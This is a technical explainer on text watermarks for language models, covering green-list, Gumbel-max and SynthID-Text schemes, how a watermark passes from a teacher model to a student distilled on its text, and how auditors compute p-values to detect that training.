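# Watermark radioactivity: how text watermarks pass from teacher models to students, and what that shows about distillation

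## Distillation, text watermarks and the idea of radioactive data

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model's provider hides in the model's text using a secret key. Readers cannot see the pattern, but anyone with the key can test for it. A student trained on a teacher's watermarked text inherits a weak version of the pattern, which the key holder can look for in the student. Researchers call text with this effect radioactive, by analogy with the radioactive markers used in medicine.

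### Next-token probabilities and distillation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, as Google DeepMind (2024) notes, single characters. A typical vocabulary holds at least 50,000 tokens, according to *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). From the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next token.

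Operators can adjust how the model draws each token. The temperature, a setting of the softmax, controls how evenly probability is spread across tokens, with higher values spreading it more evenly. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, limits the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the most probable token.

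Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. It is usually calculated as −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when a single token has all the probability, about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and higher when the probability is spread widely over many tokens. Anthropic's public explanation, *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), gives examples of higher and lower entropy. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right. A watermark works by steering choices between tokens, so it needs positions where more than one token would fit. Factual statements offer few of these, as does computer code, where one wrong token can break a program.

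There are two ways to distil a language model. In distillation from probabilities, the student learns to match all of the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position, which requires access that outsiders seldom have. Distillation from text requires only text the teacher generated, and the student learns to predict each token in it, just as it would with human-written text. Several million sampled tokens together reveal a good deal about the teacher's probabilities, including any bias a watermark has added, although a single token reveals little.

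Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, distilled from text using a method that many developers use. They gave the teacher, a chat version of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, an instruction followed by three example pairs of instructions and answers, and had it write the next twenty pairs. They repeated this to produce 100,000 pairs, or about 14 million tokens, and used them to train a model of the previous generation, Llama 1. Developers train on generated examples because hand-written ones are expensive. They may also do so unintentionally, for example when hired annotators secretly use ChatGPT for their tasks, a case that Sander and colleagues mention.

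### How a keyed watermark works

Most text watermarks of this kind leave the model alone and change only the draw. The procedure, as Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, describes it, begins with the k tokens just before the position to be filled, the watermark window. A hash function scrambles these tokens together with the secret key into one large number. Fernandez starts from h = 1 and, for each token x in the window, replaces h by

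(h · s + x) mod (2^64 − 1),

where s is the key and x is the token's number in the vocabulary. The last value of h becomes the seed of a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but is always the same for the same seed. Those numbers influence which token comes next.

To check a text for the watermark, the key holder recomputes the seed for each token from the k tokens before it, then scores the token by how strongly the pseudorandom numbers favoured it. This takes little compute because it doesn't require running the language model, and it works even on an excerpt.

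A watermark with a shorter window length k survives editing better, because a changed word affects only its own score and the seeds at the next k positions. But short sequences of tokens recur often, and the watermark favours the same next tokens each time, which skews the writing. At k = 0, it favours the same tokens at every position.

The schemes differ in what they do with the pseudorandom numbers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, use them to split the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. They add a constant δ to the logit of each green token and then sample as usual. If l is a token's original logit, its new probability is

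e^(l+δ) / Z for a green token and e^l / Z for a red one,

where Z is the sum of these numerators over the whole vocabulary.

With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, if the green tokens at some position have a combined probability of 25%, the boost raises it to 71%. If one red token has a probability of 99%, the boost to the green tokens lowers that only to about 97.4%, so the model will still almost always write the obvious word. This is the advantage over a stricter version, also in the paper, which forbids red tokens outright and may therefore make "Obama" unavailable after "Barack".

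The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, dates a different approach to the start of a leave at OpenAI, before ChatGPT came out. In this scheme, now usually known as Gumbel-max, the seed gives every token in the vocabulary its own pseudorandom number R between 0 and 1. The next token is the one with the largest value of

R^(1/p),

where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose "overcast" has p = 0.6 and R = 0.5, and "grey" has p = 0.4 and R = 0.7. The values come to about 0.31 and 0.41, and the text continues with "grey", although "overcast" was the likelier word.

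Over many seeds, "overcast" still wins 60% of the time. Taking logarithms shows why. The winner is the token with the smallest −ln(R)/p, and if R is uniform between 0 and 1, this quantity has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. When several such waits start together, the chance that a particular one ends first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. Here the rates are the tokens' probabilities, which sum to 1, so each token wins with probability p.

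A watermark with this property is called distortion-free, meaning that every token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it, averaged over all possible keys. Gumbel-max meets this definition, but the green-list scheme does not. In the 99% example, the obvious word is green under a quarter of all keys and red under the rest, so its average probability falls to about 98%. Anthropic explains the distortion-free idea with a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is as unpredictable to them as any other, but someone with the list of moves and the digits could later work out where the moves came from.

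The average over keys matters in the definition because a provider who keeps using one key favours the same token each time a window recurs with the same probabilities. A student can learn that regularity. It also makes plain Gumbel-max deterministic, as *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the same prompt and key always give the same answer, and the text can fall into loops.

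*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduces SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme that avoids the determinism with a knockout tournament. Versions of it now mark text from both Gemini and Claude. In a three-round tournament, the sampler draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. A keyed function gives each token a score of 0 or 1, and the higher-scoring token in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. Each later round uses a new keyed function, and the final winner is added to the text. A detector averages the scores of a text's tokens under all the functions, and this average tends to be higher for watermarked text.

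Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds and a window of four tokens. Each extra round adds evidence but uses up some of the entropy, so later rounds contribute less. The scheme is distortion-free for single tokens when each match has two competitors. Adding more competitors strengthens the watermark but loses that property. They also define a stricter standard that requires whole responses to keep their original probabilities. To meet it, the sampler switches the watermark off whenever a window repeats within a response.

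### From a score to a p-value

Text without a watermark can get a high score by chance. The p-value is the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high as the text being tested.

Suppose a text has 100 scored tokens, γ is 0.25, and 45 of the tokens turn out to be green. A writer without the key hits the green list a quarter of the time, so the expected count is 100 × 0.25 = 25. The standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from that figure, is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.33. The observed count is 4.6 standard deviations too high. The exact p-value adds up the binomial probabilities of every count from 45 to 100:

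Σ C(100, i) × 0.25^i × 0.75^(100−i), for i = 45 to 100, which is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Here C(100, i) is the number of ways to pick i tokens out of 100.

About one unwatermarked text in 90,000 would score this high, so screening a million unwatermarked texts of the same length at this threshold should produce about eleven false alarms. The chance that this particular text is unwatermarked is a different figure, because it also depends on how common watermarked texts are.

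Kirchenbauer and colleagues originally used a quicker test, which treats the count of green tokens as if it followed a bell curve. For 45 green tokens in 100, this gives a p-value of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is nearly six times too small. Fernandez favours tests based on the true distribution of the score. The error matters more when an accusation depends on whether the p-value falls below a threshold. It makes no practical difference when the evidence is overwhelming, as in an example from the Maryland paper where 28 of 36 tokens were green and only 9 were expected.

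For Gumbel-max, each token adds −ln(1 − R) to the score, where R is the pseudorandom number the key assigns to that token. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, and its total follows a gamma distribution, so this score also has an exact p-value. For watermarked text of T tokens, the expected total is at least T + 0.64H, where H is the sum of −p ln p over the tokens and p is the probability the model gave each one. The guaranteed excess over T therefore falls to zero as these probabilities approach 1.

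All of these p-values are valid only if each scored token is an independent trial, and repetition violates this condition. If the key happens to make "Obama" green after "Barack", a human-written article that contains "Barack Obama" thirty times will have thirty green tokens from one chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each such combination only once.

With that precaution, very faint patterns become measurable. A text with 26% green tokens instead of 25% looks ordinary at 100 tokens. Over a million tokens, the expected count is 250,000 and the standard deviation is only 433, so 260,000 green tokens would be 23 standard deviations above chance. A tester who scored enough of a model's output could therefore detect even a small fraction of a watermark picked up from another model.

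### Radioactive data

Looking for a mark in a trained model is an older idea than text watermarks, and the term "radioactive" comes from work on images. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), at Facebook AI Research and the French institute Inria, wanted to know whether a company or laboratory had trained an image classifier on a particular collection of pictures. Existing methods could guess at this from a model's behaviour, but they gave no reliable probability of error. The researchers therefore altered the pictures before anyone trained on them.

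They explain that training ignores an ordinary image watermark because the hidden pattern does not help the classifier tell one class from another. They needed a mark that training would absorb, so they designed one around how classifiers work. A classifier network first turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called its features. For each class it also has a list of weights of the same length, and it assigns the picture to the class whose weights best match the features.

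For each class, Sablayrolles and colleagues chose a secret, random direction in feature space. Using an already trained network, they adjusted the pixels of that class's pictures until the features shifted slightly in that direction. They kept the changes too small to see and left all the labels correct. During training, a class's weights build up from the features of its pictures, so the weights also shift towards that direction.

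The test measures the angle between the weights and the direction. If the classifier was not trained on marked data, the two are unrelated, and the cosine of the angle follows a distribution around zero that can be calculated exactly. This gives a p-value for each class, and Fisher's method combines them into one. A network trained from scratch represents features differently from the marking network, so the testers first use unmarked pictures to fit a linear map between the two sets of features.

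Their best-known result concerns ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. When only 1% of the pictures were marked, or roughly 13 per class, a ResNet-18 network trained from scratch gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴, with no noticeable change in accuracy.

The figure came from a network trained with random crops, a routine technique that shows the network a different part of each picture every time. With centre crops only, the p-value at 1% was about 0.2, which is not significant evidence. Sablayrolles and colleagues suspect that random crops help because they serve as varied examples that all push in the same secret direction. The result also depended on the type of network. At 1%, the p-value was near 10⁻⁷ for a ResNet-50 but 0.007 for a VGG-16.

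Testers who could not inspect the weights had to compare the model's errors on marked and unmarked pictures, which worked only once about 20% of the training set carried the mark. Sablayrolles and colleagues also assumed that the trainer was not looking for marks, and they concede that analyzing the features would probably expose the secret directions.

An appendix to the paper reports a small distillation experiment in which the mark passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a teacher network on partly marked pictures, used its full output probabilities to train a student, and then tested the student for the mark. The p-value was about 0.03 when 1% of the original pictures carried the mark, and it fell below 10⁻³ once 2% did.

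Text, by contrast, needs no specially designed mark for training to absorb. A language model learns to predict the next token, and text watermarks affect how that token is chosen. Providers had adopted these watermarks to recognise machine-written text, without considering how the text might affect other models. In 2024, Sander and colleagues asked, "What occurs when watermarked text is employed as fine-tuning data?" They took up the word "radioactive" and gave it a statistical definition. A set of texts is radioactive at level α if a test can reject, with a p-value below α, the hypothesis that a given model did not train on it.

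## How the watermark enters the student's weights

A student begins as an existing model and trains on the teacher's text. At each position in the text, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability q. The training program computes the loss as −ln q for the token that comes next in the text and adjusts the weights slightly to lower this loss. The student never receives the watermark key, and nothing in the procedure refers to a watermark.

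### From marked text to changed probabilities

The adjustment is simplest to follow in the logits. If the text continues with token y, lowering the loss means raising y's logit in proportion to 1 − q for that token, and lowering every other token's logit in proportion to its own q. Over many visits to the same context, the average push on a token is

f − q,

where f is the share of visits on which the text continued with that token. The pushes cancel out only when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

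A watermark changes those frequencies. In the earlier green-list example, the boost raised the green tokens' combined probability from 25% to 71%. If a student starts at 25%, each training step on that context raises its green probability, on average, until it reaches 71%. Fine-tuning usually ends long before then, because each step is small and most contexts appear only a few times. The student's watermark is therefore usually weaker than the teacher's.

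This transfer depends on the provider keeping the same key. With a fixed key, a window has the same green list every time it appears, so it pushes the student toward the same tokens each time. If the provider drew a new key for every response, the list for a given window would keep changing and the pushes would largely cancel.

The green lists of different windows are unrelated, even when the windows differ by only one word. Sander and colleagues point out that a student can therefore show the mark only after windows that occurred in its marked training text. It learns many separate associations, each making certain tokens slightly more likely after one window. It does not learn the key or the rule that produced the lists, so it cannot extend the mark to new windows. The exception is k = 0, where a single list applies everywhere and the student can learn all of it.

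A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 windows at k = 1, 2.5 billion at k = 2 and 125 trillion at k = 3. The training set that Sander and colleagues used had only 14 million tokens, so most possible windows of two or more tokens could not appear in it. But language is repetitive, and some windows, such as "of the", appear often. Sander and colleagues argue that shorter windows leave a stronger mark because the same combination of window and next token is more likely to repeat, which helps the student memorise it.

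### Why a distortion-free watermark can be learned

A student can learn more than the teacher's ordinary probabilities from text with a distortion-free watermark, because it only sees text made with one key, and any single key biases the choice of token after a given window. These biases cancel out only when averaged over all possible keys.

Suppose a provider uses Gumbel-max with a two-token window. After the window "a very", the only two candidates are "small" and "large", and the key gives "small" R = 0.9 and "large" R = 0.4. These values are the same wherever "a very" occurs. The model's probabilities, however, depend on the whole text so far. The sampler picks the token with the larger value of R^(1/p):

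| Text so far | Probability of "small" / "large" | Score of "small" / "large" | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| They live in a very | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.81 / 0.16 | small |
| They asked for a very | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.70 / 0.27 | small |
| An elephant is a very | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.12 / 0.38 | large |

In the second row, an unmarked model would write "large" seven times out of ten, but the marked model writes "small" every time. In the third row, the model's top word is probable enough to override the key. With these two values of R, the marked model picks "small" whenever that word's probability is above about 10%. A student trained on many such sentences will see "small" after "a very" almost everywhere the word is plausible, and will raise its probability there.

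Another key might give "large" the higher number, and "large" would then be chosen in all three rows. Averaged over all keys, "small" would be chosen in the second row exactly 30% of the time. The scheme is unbiased in that sense, but a student trained on text generated with one key learns that key's bias.

### Teaching a model the watermark on purpose

Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, tried to put watermarks into a model's weights deliberately. A provider that publishes a model's weights cannot make users run a special sampler, but a model that had learned the watermark would produce watermarked text under ordinary sampling. The researchers also wanted to know whether a forger could use the same method to imitate another company's watermark.

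They tested both kinds of distillation, with Llama 2 7B as teacher and student. To distil from probabilities, they ran ordinary web text through both models. At each position they took the teacher's next-token probabilities P, as altered by the watermark, and trained the student's probabilities Q to match them by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ P ln(P / Q), summed over the vocabulary.

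The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The web text needs no watermark, because the student learns from the teacher's altered probabilities, not from the token that actually comes next. This method requires both models to have the same vocabulary.

For distillation from text, the watermarked teacher wrote 640,000 passages of 256 tokens each, and the student was fine-tuned on them for one pass. With either method, the student processed about 164 million tokens.

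Each student then wrote 5,000 passages of 200 tokens with ordinary sampling, and Gu and colleagues computed a watermark p-value for each passage. The table gives the medians. Text from a model with no watermark has a median of about 0.5.

| Scheme | Watermarked teacher | Student distilled from probabilities | Student distilled from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, k = 0, δ = 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
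| Green list, k = 1, δ = 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, k = 1, δ = 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Green list, k = 2, δ = 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max, k = 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max, k = 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max, k = 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With a single fixed green list, the students' text was about as strongly marked as the teacher's. The students' mark weakened as the window grew, although the teacher's text was equally easy to detect at every window length from one token up. One would expect this if students learn each window separately.

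For windows of two or more tokens, Gu and colleagues added up the tokens' ID numbers and used the sum to choose the green list. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so at k = 2 there are only about 64,000 possible sums. A student that had learned the addition rule would have needed to learn only about twice as many lists as at k = 1. Yet the median p-value for the student distilled from text rose from about 10⁻⁶ at k = 1 to 0.1 at k = 2, which also suggests that the student had not learned the rule.

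The researchers also tried a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues that uses no window. Its key is a long sequence of random scores, and each position in the text takes the next set of scores in the sequence. Students learned this watermark too, most strongly when every passage started at the same point in the sequence. The mark weakened when passages could start at any of 256 points. A bias can therefore recur with the position in the passage as well as with a window.

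Gu and colleagues also tested how much a fixed key matters by marking half the training passages with one key and half with another. The student picked up both marks, but each much more weakly than with a single key. For the green-list scheme at k = 1, the median p-value rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ with a single key to 0.01 for one of the two keys and 0.03 for the other. For Gumbel-max at k = 2, it rose from 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 0.003 and 0.004. Adding more keys would bring the training text closer to the average over all keys, where a distortion-free scheme leaves no bias for the student to learn.

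The watermark remained detectable when the student's operator changed the sampling method, and it became clearer at lower temperatures. With greedy decoding, the median p-value for the Gumbel-max student distilled from text fell from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²². Training must therefore have moved tokens favoured by the watermark to the top of the student's ranking.

The watermark also passed to Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model whose tokenizer differs from the teacher's. The median p-values were 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the green-list scheme at k = 1 and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Gumbel-max at k = 2. The student can learn that certain words tend to follow others without sharing the teacher's vocabulary, and the tester can split the student's text with the teacher's tokenizer before scoring it.

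Students distilled from text also picked up the watermark's side effects. Gumbel-max at k = 2 makes the teacher repeat itself, and 34% of the three-token sequences in its passages were duplicates. The student trained on those passages also had 34% duplicates, but the student that learned from probabilities on human-written text had only 11%.

### How much text it takes

Gu and colleagues repeated the training on between 5 million and 164 million tokens of text. The watermark was faintly present even at 5 million tokens, and it grew stronger with more text and showed no sign of levelling off. For the green-list scheme at k = 2, they also trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for five times as long and on more data, and its median p-value fell from 0.1 to 0.012. They concluded that subtler watermarks are harder to learn and need more data, but are still learnable.

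Their p-values also depend on passage length. For a green list with γ = 0.25, a p-value of 0.1 on 200 tokens corresponds to about 29% green tokens instead of 25%. The same rate over 20,000 independent tokens would give a p-value far below 10⁻³⁰. A student that has learned a good deal of the watermark can therefore look almost unmarked in a short passage.

Later studies that tested more text found clear signs of a watermark. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 7B student on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs written by a teacher with the SynthID-Text watermark. With the scheme's window parameter set to 2, they scored 20,000 tokens of the student's own text and got a median p-value of about 9 × 10⁻²⁰, compared with 0.38 without a watermark. Their scheme, teacher and training data also differed from those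 of Gu and colleagues, so the longer test may not explain the whole difference.

The training set can also be much smaller than 164 million tokens. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. The watermark favours green tokens in contexts that activate particular experts. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, which has no experts, on 40,000 marked texts of 512 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens. Their detector flagged 79% of the student's texts with one teacher and 81% with another, compared with between 1% and 2% for students trained on unmarked text. The student had learned to favour green tokens in the right contexts, even though it lacks the component that selects those contexts in the teacher.

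Reasoning traces, the worked steps a teacher writes before its answer, can pass on the watermark with even fewer examples. For the TextSeal paper, Sander and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter student on between 1,991 and 2,408 mathematical traces per watermark. They tested plain Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text, and TextSeal itself, which is a version of Gumbel-max that switches at random between two keys. All three were distortion-free and used a window of three tokens, and all three passed clearly to the student.

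This result looks very different from the weak one that Gu and colleagues got with Gumbel-max at k = 3, but the two tests measured different things. Gu and colleagues looked for the watermark in short new passages. Sander and colleagues tested the student on the same text that had exposed it to the watermark. They fed it its own training traces and scored the token it ranked most likely at each position, more than a million tokens in all. Their result shows that a small set of traces can leave a learned bias, but not that the bias would be visible in text the student writes for its users.

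Two of their comparisons fit the account of how students learn the mark. In the first, the p-value for TextSeal was about 10⁻⁸⁴ when the test weighted every position equally, and about 10⁻¹¹⁰ when it gave more weight to high-entropy positions, where the key has more influence over the choice of token. In the second, every student received the same number of traces, and plain Gumbel-max left the strongest mark. They attribute this to its deterministic choice of token, which gives the student the most consistent examples.

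### A direction in weight space

All these experiments detect the mark through the student's predictions or its text. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues looked at the weights themselves in *Watermark Basins* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of the same base model on mathematical reasoning traces from the same teacher, using the same prompts and training method. Only one student's traces carried a watermark, and both students learned the task.

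A model's weights are a long list of numbers, so one can treat the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are weights. Training moves the model from one point to another. Let d be the change from the base model to the marked student, and c the change from the base model to the unmarked one. Chang and colleagues call the direction of c the task direction. To find what was different about the marked student, they subtracted the part of d that lies along c:

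w = d − (⟨d, c⟩ / ‖c‖²) c.

Here ⟨d, c⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of d and c, and ‖c‖² is the same sum for c with itself. Suppose there are only two weights, with d = (3, 1) and c = (4, 0). Then ⟨d, c⟩ = 12 and ‖c‖² = 16, so the part to subtract is 0.75 × (4, 0) = (3, 0). This leaves w = (0, 1), which is at right angles to the task direction. They call the direction of w the watermark direction.

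The marked student's weights were shifted by various amounts along the watermark direction and the task direction, and the student was tested for the watermark at each point. A small step along the watermark direction made the mark undetectable, while much larger steps along the task direction left it detectable. The region where the mark persists has been called a watermark basin, and described as wide in the task direction and narrow in the watermark direction.

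Part of this result follows from the definition of w. Subtracting all of w from the marked student leaves the base model plus a multiple of c, neither of which had any contact with the watermark, so the mark had to disappear at some point during the subtraction. The informative finding is how soon it disappeared, compared with how far the student could move in the task direction and still keep the mark. Changing how much of the task this student had learned had little effect on the mark.

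The subtraction does not quite isolate the watermark's effect, although Chang and colleagues describe w as the part of the change that only the watermark can explain. The teacher wrote the two sets of traces separately, so their wording also differed. Subtracting the changes in two students trained on different unmarked traces from the same teacher would also leave a remainder. The map comes from one student and one key, so it shows that the mark can have this shape but not how often it does.

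They did measure many more students when they tested how later changes to the weights line up with the watermark direction. Compressing a student moved it at least a thousand times further at right angles to that direction than along it, and additional reinforcement learning barely moved it along that direction. They take this as a reason such changes leave the watermark in place. But in a space with about three billion dimensions, almost any unrelated change will be nearly at right angles to a given direction. A random change would typically have only about 0.002% of its length along that direction.

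By that standard, further fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning traces stands out, because up to 5.3% of the change it produced lay along the watermark direction, pointing back towards the unmarked student. Chang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the student stayed in the basin, because a test on the original distillation traces could usually still detect the mark. In their appendix, they caution that this test shows the student still has those traces memorised, which doesn't establish that the watermark survives in the weights. Detection fell sharply on other prompts.

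The geometry also doesn't show how the network stores the watermark. The difference between any two sets of weights is a single direction, whether it comes from one mechanism in one layer or from thousands of small adjustments, each tied to a different window. The way students learn the watermark suggests many small adjustments, but the map cannot separate them or show which weights hold them.

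## Testing a student whose weights are available

An auditor who can read a student's next-token predictions has a much stronger test for an inherited watermark than one who can read only its replies. Sander and colleagues designed such a test in a 2024 paper, and later studies have reused it. How well the test works depends on what the auditor knows about the student's training data.

### Four kinds of access

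An auditor has open-weight access when the developer publishes the student's weights or shares them with the auditor. The auditor can then feed any text into the student and read the probability it gives to each possible next token. With black-box access, the auditor can only send prompts and read the replies, as with most chatbots.

In the supervised setting, the auditor has the teacher outputs that the student may have trained on. A provider would have these if the developer used an identifiable account and the provider kept every output sent to that account. In the unsupervised setting, the auditor has no such records, perhaps because the developer used other customers' accounts to hide its identity. Sander and colleagues regard this as the most realistic case. The two kinds of model access and two kinds of data access give four settings.

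Two fractions describe a particular case:

ρ = |D_T| / |D| and d = |D_T| / |R|.

Here D is the student's fine-tuning data, D_T is the part of it that the watermarked teacher wrote, R is the set of teacher outputs in the auditor's records, and the bars denote the size of each set. The first fraction, ρ, is the watermarked share, and the second, d, is the degree of supervision, the fraction of the auditor's records that the student trained on. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 answers from a teacher and puts 5,000 of them into a training set of 50,000 texts. The watermarked share is 10%. If the provider kept all 100,000 answers, the degree of supervision is 5%. In the unsupervised setting, d is close to zero.

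Sander and colleagues define radioactivity relative to a particular statistical test. The test must give a p-value below α, and its null hypothesis, H₀, must include every case in which the student did not train on the dataset. For a whole teacher model, H₀ must instead include every case in which the student trained on none of the teacher's outputs. This requirement protects innocent developers, because without it a test might reject H₀ for a reason unrelated to the teacher, such as an unusual writing style. Since radioactivity depends on the test as well as the text, the same dataset can be strongly radioactive for one test and undetectable with another.

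### Reading marked text through the student

A student shows the mark only after windows that it met in marked training text, and its own replies may contain few of them. Open-weight access lets the auditor supply the right windows. Sander and colleagues call their method "reading mode", and for a green-list watermark it has four steps:

1. The auditor takes text that the teacher wrote with the watermark. In the supervised setting, this is the text on record. In the unsupervised setting, the auditor has the teacher write new text of the kind the student probably trained on.
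2. The auditor feeds the text into the student and notes the token the student ranks most likely at each position. Whatever the student predicts, the text continues with the teacher's own next token.
3. For each position, the auditor hashes the key with the k tokens of the text just before it, which gives the green list for that window. The prediction scores 1 if it is on the list and 0 if it is not.
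4. The auditor adds up the scores and calculates how likely an innocent student would be to reach at least that total.

The following made-up example uses a two-token window and the marked sentence "They moved to a small house near the river".

| Window | Teacher's next word | Student's prediction | Is the prediction green? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to a | small | new | no | 0 |
| a small | house | town | yes | 1 |
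| small house | near | in | no | 0 |
| house near | the | the | yes | 1 |

The score excludes the teacher's own words. They tend to be green whichever student is being tested, so they are not evidence about the student.

The auditor computes the p-value with the same binomial sum as for ordinary text, but uses the student's predictions instead of the text's own tokens. For Gumbel-max, the auditor likewise uses the ordinary score and its gamma distribution.

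The test does not require the student to generate text. Sander and colleagues ran a million tokens through a seven-billion-parameter student in about two hours on a single graphics processor. The auditor needs only the student's predictions, so a company could run the test on its own closed model without handing over the weights.

### Why the test skips repeated windows

An innocent student has had no contact with the key, so its predictions should be green at the base rate γ. This holds the first time a window appears in a text, because the teacher chose every token up to that point before it used that window's green list. The text so far therefore contains no information about the list.

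When a window repeats, the text already contains the token that the teacher wrote after it the first time, and that token was probably green. Sander and colleagues give the example of a passage that contains "The weather is nice" twice, where "nice" is green after "weather is". Language models readily copy from earlier in a text, so even a student that was not trained on watermarked text is likely to predict the second "nice", and counting this prediction would make it look as if the student had learned the watermark.

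The auditor therefore de-duplicates by scoring each combination of window and token only once in the whole test, as with ordinary text. The auditor also skips any position whose window has already occurred in the student's input.

Sander and colleagues state the condition for a valid test as a proposition. Each scored item consists of k + 1 tokens, the window and the student's prediction. If the student did not train on the watermarked data, the total score of N items follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability γ, provided that

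- no two items are the same, and
- no item already occurs in the context the student had when it made the prediction.

The proof assumes an ideal hash function, under which the green lists of different windows are unrelated, so each new item is independently green with probability γ. The rule used in practice is slightly stricter than the proposition requires, because it skips a repeated window whatever the student predicts after it.

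The researchers checked the second rule on a student fine-tuned only on unmarked text. Valid p-values for such a student should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. With both rules in place and about a million scored tokens per test, the p-values had a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.27. When the researchers counted each combination once but did not exclude copying, the mean fell to 0.053, so an auditor would have wrongly concluded far too often that this student had trained on watermarked text. In the black-box version of the test, the same omission lowered the average p-value to below 10⁻³⁰.

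### Remaining limits on the p-values

Sander and colleagues ran a larger check on marked text from eight watermark settings, covering the green-list and Gumbel-max schemes with windows of one to four tokens. They divided the text into 24 segments and scored more than 1.5 million tokens for each. The innocent student's p-values again averaged close to 0.5, though slightly below it. The researchers suspect some dependence remains between items that share shorter sequences of tokens.

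Two dozen tests of one student can reveal a badly biased average, but it would take hundreds of thousands of independent tests to confirm that a threshold of 10⁻⁵ really gives only one false alarm in 100,000 tests. For p-values that small, the auditor has to rely on the proposition.

The proposition's probabilities are also calculated over random keys, whereas a provider uses one key for a long time. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how a fixed key can favour common phrases by chance, shifting the green share of ordinary text from 50% to, for example, 50.5%. Over 225,000 independent tokens, that shift would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶. De-duplication reduces the problem because a common phrase then counts no more than a rare one. But innocent models make many of the same predictions, so a key that happens to give one of them a high green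 share on a given set of texts will probably do the same for others.

That paper tested 50 candidate keys for each configuration on 100 unmarked texts of 800 characters and kept the key whose p-values were closest to uniform. This removes badly behaved keys but is a coarse check, because the texts contain only about 20,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token. The green share of a sample that size varies by about 0.35 percentage points by chance, so a shift of half a point could easily go unnoticed. An auditor can guard against this by running the same test, with the same key and texts, on several models known not to have been trained on the teacher's output.

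The test can also fail because of the watermark's design. WaterMax, a scheme examined in the paper, has the model write several candidate passages and keeps the one with the highest watermark score. This favors passages in which the likely next words are green, and an innocent student tends to predict likely words. On about 100,000 tokens of WaterMax text, the test gave a false alarm with a p-value of 10⁻⁶. With an ordinary green-list watermark, the p-value was 0.93, because an ordinary sampler uses a window's green list only after it has written the window.

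### The experiment with two generations of Llama

Sander and colleagues tested the method on their 100,000 instruction pairs (about 14 million tokens) from the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The teacher used a green-list watermark with δ = 3, γ = 0.25 and k = 2, and sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with a nucleus threshold of 0.95. About 100 tokens of its text were enough to detect the watermark with a p-value of 10⁻⁶. The researchers also generated an unmarked set and removed unfinished answers and near-duplicate instructions.

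They then mixed marked and unmarked pairs into six training sets of equal size, with watermarked shares of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100%. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 1 7B on each set for 3,000 steps, or about three passes through the data. They chose Llama 1 as the student to avoid biases from a shared base model, since Meta had trained it on different data from Llama 2.

The open-weight test scored 225,000 predictions. The supervised auditor used the watermarked texts from the student's training set. The unsupervised auditor used watermarked instructions that the same teacher had generated but that were not in the student's training set.

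In the supervised setting, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ when only 1% of the training data was watermarked. That 1% amounts to about 140,000 tokens, so the auditor had less text to score than in the other tests. In the unsupervised setting, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the training data was watermarked and below 10⁻¹⁰ at 10%. For the student trained on no watermarked text, the p-values were consistent with chance.

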